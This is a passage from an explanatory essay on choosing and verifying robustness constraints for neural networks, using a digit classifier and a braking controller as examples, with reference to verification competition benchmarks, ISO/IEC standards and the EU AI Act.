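A high percentage can even result from too large a radius. At 0.3, the radius used for digits in the table, the ball can include images that people read as a different digit, so the percentage can include mistakes as successes. Tramèr and colleagues note that high robustness scores had led researchers to consider robust digit classification on MNIST nearly solved.

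Reporting the network's confidence is simpler still, but it guarantees nothing without L. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on the same colour photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 between its two highest raw scores, but changing the photograph by a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A network with an L of 1 was certified to keep its answer for any change up to a distance of about 0.24.

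## Deciding how much strength to trade for understandability

A designer who can verify one constraint and explain another still has to choose which one to verify. Casadio and colleagues consider CR the easiest constraint to interpret, but they advise designers to avoid both CR and SCR, and to train with LR when the goal is to verify SR. Engineers mostly do the opposite, verifying CR for classifiers and often verifying rules written by experts in the field for controllers.

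### Whether to avoid CR

The best-known argument against CR is that it can contradict itself when examples with different labels are close together. Casadio and colleagues also have a second argument, which concerns training. Their training program minimises

total loss = α × ordinary loss + β × penalty

They set α to 1 and β to 0.2. A designer raises β to make the network's output more stable. But CR and SCR refer to the correct class, so they also penalize a network that reads a 7 as a 1 throughout the ball, even though its answer never changes. Raising β therefore puts more weight on accuracy as well as stability. SR and LR avoid this because they compare the network's outputs with one another, not with the correct class.

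This is a reason to train with SR or LR, but not to avoid verifying CR. People who send letters want the sorting machine's answers to be stable and right. A designer who wants to measure stability alone can replace the correct class with the network's own answer on the original image. For SCR, the training program can run the network on the original image first and treat its answer as a constant, although Casadio and colleagues say the replacement doesn't work there because finding that answer requires "arg max".

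The best argument for CR is that it describes the consequence users care about when a machine acts only on the predicted digit, such as a letter going to the wrong town. Casadio and colleagues would reply that a small change to an ambiguous image should sometimes change its class. That matters if the dataset has many ambiguous images, or if someone uses the probabilities. Otherwise, their advice to avoid CR seems too strict for a finished classifier. (A designer can still train with LR and verify CR.)

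### Requirements that experts write

Experts can also state what they want without mentioning small changes. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls such requirements domain-specific properties, and its main example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A neural network receives five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and either advises one of four turns or reports that there is no conflict. The system's designers wrote nine properties for it. Under one of them, the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

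An aviation expert can judge this requirement immediately because it contains no δ or L. For the verifier, "straight ahead" still has to be translated into a range of angles. The requirement also leaves a lot out. A network could satisfy it while switching between strong left and right turns whenever a sensor reading flickers, which is the kind of behaviour robustness constraints exist to rule out.

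Familiar words can also make a formal requirement harder to reason about. Siu and colleagues review experiments by Vinter and colleagues in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z tended to reason informally, instead of following the logic, when a specification referred to real-world things. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

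A requirement that is simple for an expert can be complicated for a verifier. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark in which a network predicts how to run an electricity grid. One requirement, which any power engineer would understand, is that the power flowing through each line stays within its limits. But checking the requirements involves sines and cosines, which version 1.0 of VNN-LIB didn't support, so the benchmark's designers built the calculation into the network.

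Digits pose a more basic difficulty, because nobody can write a rule for which pixels make a 7. Expert requirements can therefore replace robustness constraints only when each input has its own meaning, and even then they work better as an addition. Collins Aerospace, for example, contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, along with three kinds of requirement: robustness around a measured input, monotonicity (if certain readings shift in one direction, the estimate must not move the wrong way), and "if-then" rules that give an expected range of estimates for a range of inputs.

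The braking controller shows why such combinations help. In the earlier example, with L at 10, LR around 20 metres allowed the pressure to fall from 44% to 35% between 20.4 and 20.5 metres. Suppose a brake engineer adds the rule that pressure never rises as the obstacle gets farther away. The pressure is 40% at 20 metres, so it can't be above 40% at 20.4 metres, and the largest possible drop shrinks from 9 percentage points to 5. The new rule makes the specification longer and stronger, but probably easier to understand too, because it rules out behaviour the engineer wouldn't expect.

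### What the verification competition uses

CR is the most common constraint in the annual verification competition. At least ten of the 30 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 test whether a classifier keeps giving the expected class, and these contain 2,155 of the 3,618 tasks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) also use CR as their example of robustness when they describe the previous year's rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

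The table shows some of the variety in the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What can change | What must hold | Closest constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Each number in a colour photograph, by up to 1/255 | The class stays the same | CR |
| MetaRoom | The camera's position or angle | The class stays the same | CR |
| safeNLP | The wording of a sentence | The class stays the same | CR |
| cGAN | The requested distance to a vehicle in a generated image, and four noise values | The distance estimated from the image stays close to the requested one | SR |
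| LinearizeNN | An aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, and two values for its surroundings | The steering output stays close to a linear formula | LR, loosely |
| ACAS Xu | The positions and speeds of two aircraft | The advice follows the engineers' rules | None |

Several benchmarks keep the simple conclusion of CR but replace the pixel ball with more meaningful input changes. MetaRoom, for example, covers camera movements of about 0.01 millimetres. People can easily see that this guarantee is very small, which would be much harder with limits on pixels. The verifier still receives a range for each pixel, and those ranges can include images that no camera movement would produce.

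In safeNLP, a program rewrites a sentence in several ways, a language model turns each version into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks the smallest box that contains all the lists. People can read the sentences but can't tell what else the box contains.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses LR. LinearizeNN comes closest, because its limit on the output depends on the input. VNN-LIB 1.0 couldn't express such a limit, so the benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the network's inputs to its output. Version 2.0 allows such linear conditions, and every benchmark in the competition's main track is now available in the new format.

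The old format made LR awkward to write. The teams that enter verifiers also vote on which benchmarks count in the main track, and they have little reason to vote for constraints their programs can't check. The absence of LR therefore doesn't show that designers found it too hard to understand.

The results show that CR is practical to verify in many cases. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track with a proof or a counterexample. But a larger ε can still reduce both a network's accuracy and the share of inputs for which CR can be proved. One benchmark uses networks trained to resist changes to small colour photographs. With ε at 2/255, a network correctly classified 83.5% of the original photographs, and a verifier proved CR for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained and tested with ε at 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. CR is worded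 the same way in both cases, so the drop comes from strength alone.

### What standards and laws ask for

The international standard for proving robustness also distinguishes between classifiers and controllers. In part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the standards bodies describe four kinds of property:

- Stability means that the output stays the same as the inputs vary. ISO/IEC recommends it for classification and other decisions, where it amounts to CR or its variant with the network's own label.
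- Sensitivity measures how much the output varies. ISO/IEC considers it especially suitable for networks that output quantities, and a requirement usually sets a fixed limit on the variation, as SR does.
- Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most, such as whether a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels. Experts may disagree about the right answer, and ISO/IEC suggests that they could vote.
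- Reachability concerns what happens over many decisions, such as whether an aircraft can end up in a collision.

A designer following this standard would choose CR for the digit classifier and SR for the braking controller. The list has no separate entry for LR, but ISO/IEC says its list is not exhaustive. A designer who uses stability or sensitivity has to define the inputs the requirement covers, and sensitivity also needs a threshold. The standard doesn't provide values for either.

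Even the ISO/IEC text has a confusing definition. It defines sensitivity as how much the output varies when the inputs change, but adds that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. The second statement seems backwards.

ISO/IEC still lists the first edition, from August 2023, as the published edition. In a draft of part 3, it defines stability as an AI system's ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations". That definition suits a digit classifier but not a braking controller, whose output should change with distance.

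Legal requirements are less specific. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers will have to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and take appropriate measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't prescribe a formula or a value of ε, so a provider could offer proofs of any of the four constraints as evidence, but would still have to justify its choice.

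In aviation, companies need approval from certification authorities for safety-critical functions. Collins Aerospace describes checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. It has written a report with EASA, the European aviation regulator, on using formal methods for this purpose. Collins combines robustness, monotonicity and if-then rules, which suggests that a company seeking approval shouldn't expect one constraint to be enough.

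### A decision procedure

A designer can choose between constraints by answering five questions.

1. **Who has to approve the constraint?** The designer should test people from that group, and shouldn't assume that a formal-methods expert will read it correctly. In the capture-the-flag experiment, Siu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between familiarity with formal methods and score. If the approver can't read formulas, they should approve a plain statement, and someone else should check that it follows from the formula.

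2. **What harm would a misreading cause, and what harm would a weaker guarantee allow?** A misreading is most dangerous when people think the guarantee is stronger than it is. Someone who mistakes LR for SR with the matching limit loses little, because the network satisfies both. Someone who thinks LR around one reading limits the change between any two readings may leave out a safeguard the car needs. To judge the weaker guarantee, the designer can list cases that it allows and the stronger one forbids. If experts consider all of them harmless, the extra strength isn't worth any loss of understanding.

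3. **Do the input and output units relate?** If an expert can say how fast the output should change with the input, L has a meaning and LR can be stated directly. If not, the designer should keep L out of what the approver reads.

4. **Can the designer derive a simple statement from the strong constraint?** If so, engineers can work with the strong constraint while everyone else reads the statement. The trade-off then affects far fewer people, although someone still has to check the derivation.

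5. **Can the designer verify the constraint?** A strong constraint without a proof guarantees nothing. If the verifier times out or can't express the constraint, the designer can use a smaller ε, build the constraint into the network, or verify a weaker constraint and state only what follows from that one.

The answers differ for the two example networks. Here the classifier belongs to a mail-sorting machine that sends uncertain letters to a clerk.

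| | Digit classifier | Braking controller |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The manager of the sorting office | A brake engineer |
| Dangerous misreading | The guarantee covers every 7 | The guarantee limits the change between any two readings |
| What the weaker guarantee allows | CR allows large drops in confidence | SR allows the largest permitted jump after a tiny sensor error |
| Do the units relate? | No | Yes |
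| Simple statement | A certified radius | L itself, in points per metre |
| Way to get a proof | Build in L, or verify SR around chosen images | Build in L, or verify LR with linear conditions |

### The digit classifier

The engineers can require this classifier to satisfy LR and give the manager a certified radius without explaining L. CR alone isn't enough because it doesn't limit how far confidence can fall, and a large enough fall could send a letter to the clerk.

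The machine constantly receives new letters, so the engineers should build L into the network to give each letter its own radius.

If the engineers can't replace an existing network, they can verify SR around a set of test images instead. This gives one distance that applies to every image with a large enough margin, rather than a separate radius for each.

The engineers should switch to CR if the machine uses only the predicted digit and they need proofs only for a fixed set of images. Proofs of SR and LR establish the label only indirectly, so they can fail to certify an image whose label never changes within the ball. Proving CR directly avoids this problem, and its formula is already close to the sentence the manager will read. If the dataset contains nearly identical images with different labels, the engineers should return to SR or LR, or correct the labels.

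They should also change the constraint if pixel changes are not the main problem. Letters often arrive at a slight angle, and a certified pixel radius is little evidence of how the network handles rotation. ISO/IEC gives the example of requiring a network to keep the same label when an image rotates by up to 5 degrees. For a sorting machine, this version of CR could be more useful and easier to understand than LR with pixel distance, if a verifier can handle it.

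### The braking controller

The braking controller's specification can use LR directly because a brake engineer can interpret an L of, say, 4 percentage points per metre. Small sensor errors are probably much more common than large ones, so LR's tighter limit on their effects matters in ordinary driving.

The best option is to build L into the network, which removes the dangerous misreading. The statement could be "for any two distances, the brake commands differ by at most 4 percentage points per metre of difference between the distances".

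If the network already exists, the engineers can verify LR around individual distances. The formula contains an absolute value, but they can remove it by checking each side of the original reading separately. Suppose the pressure is 40% at 20 metres. For distances d from 20 to 20.5 metres, the conditions are

40 − 4(d − 20) − 0.01 ≤ f(d) ≤ 40 + 4(d − 20) + 0.01

Two similar conditions cover distances from 19.5 to 20 metres. The 0.01 is a small allowance that LR doesn't include. Without it, the permitted change would shrink to zero near 20 metres, but the computer's rounding errors would not. The allowance also stops the verifier from reporting the original reading as a counterexample. A hundredth of a percentage point should make no difference to the car, but the engineers should include the allowance in the statement they approve.

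LR isn't enough on its own, since a controller that never brakes satisfies it with L = 0. The brake engineer should add requirements such as "at 5 metres or less, the brakes are fully on", and the designer has to check that these are compatible with L. Meeting all of these requirements, including LR, still doesn't prove that the car stops in time. Stopping in time is a reachability property, and proving it also requires a model of the car's speed and the road.

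Tests with brake engineers could reverse the choice of LR. If the engineers understand SR but keep misjudging LR, the designer could state SR at several distances, such as "an error of up to 10 centimetres changes the command by at most 0.4 points, and an error of up to half a metre by at most 2 points". This is weaker and longer than LR, but it contains no rate for people to misinterpret.

Adding a second input, such as speed, would also be a reason to replace the single L with a separate limit for each input. If the car needs an emergency function that suddenly applies full pressure at a certain distance, no useful L can hold across that jump. The designer should then apply LR on each side of the jump and let the brake engineer specify exactly where it occurs.
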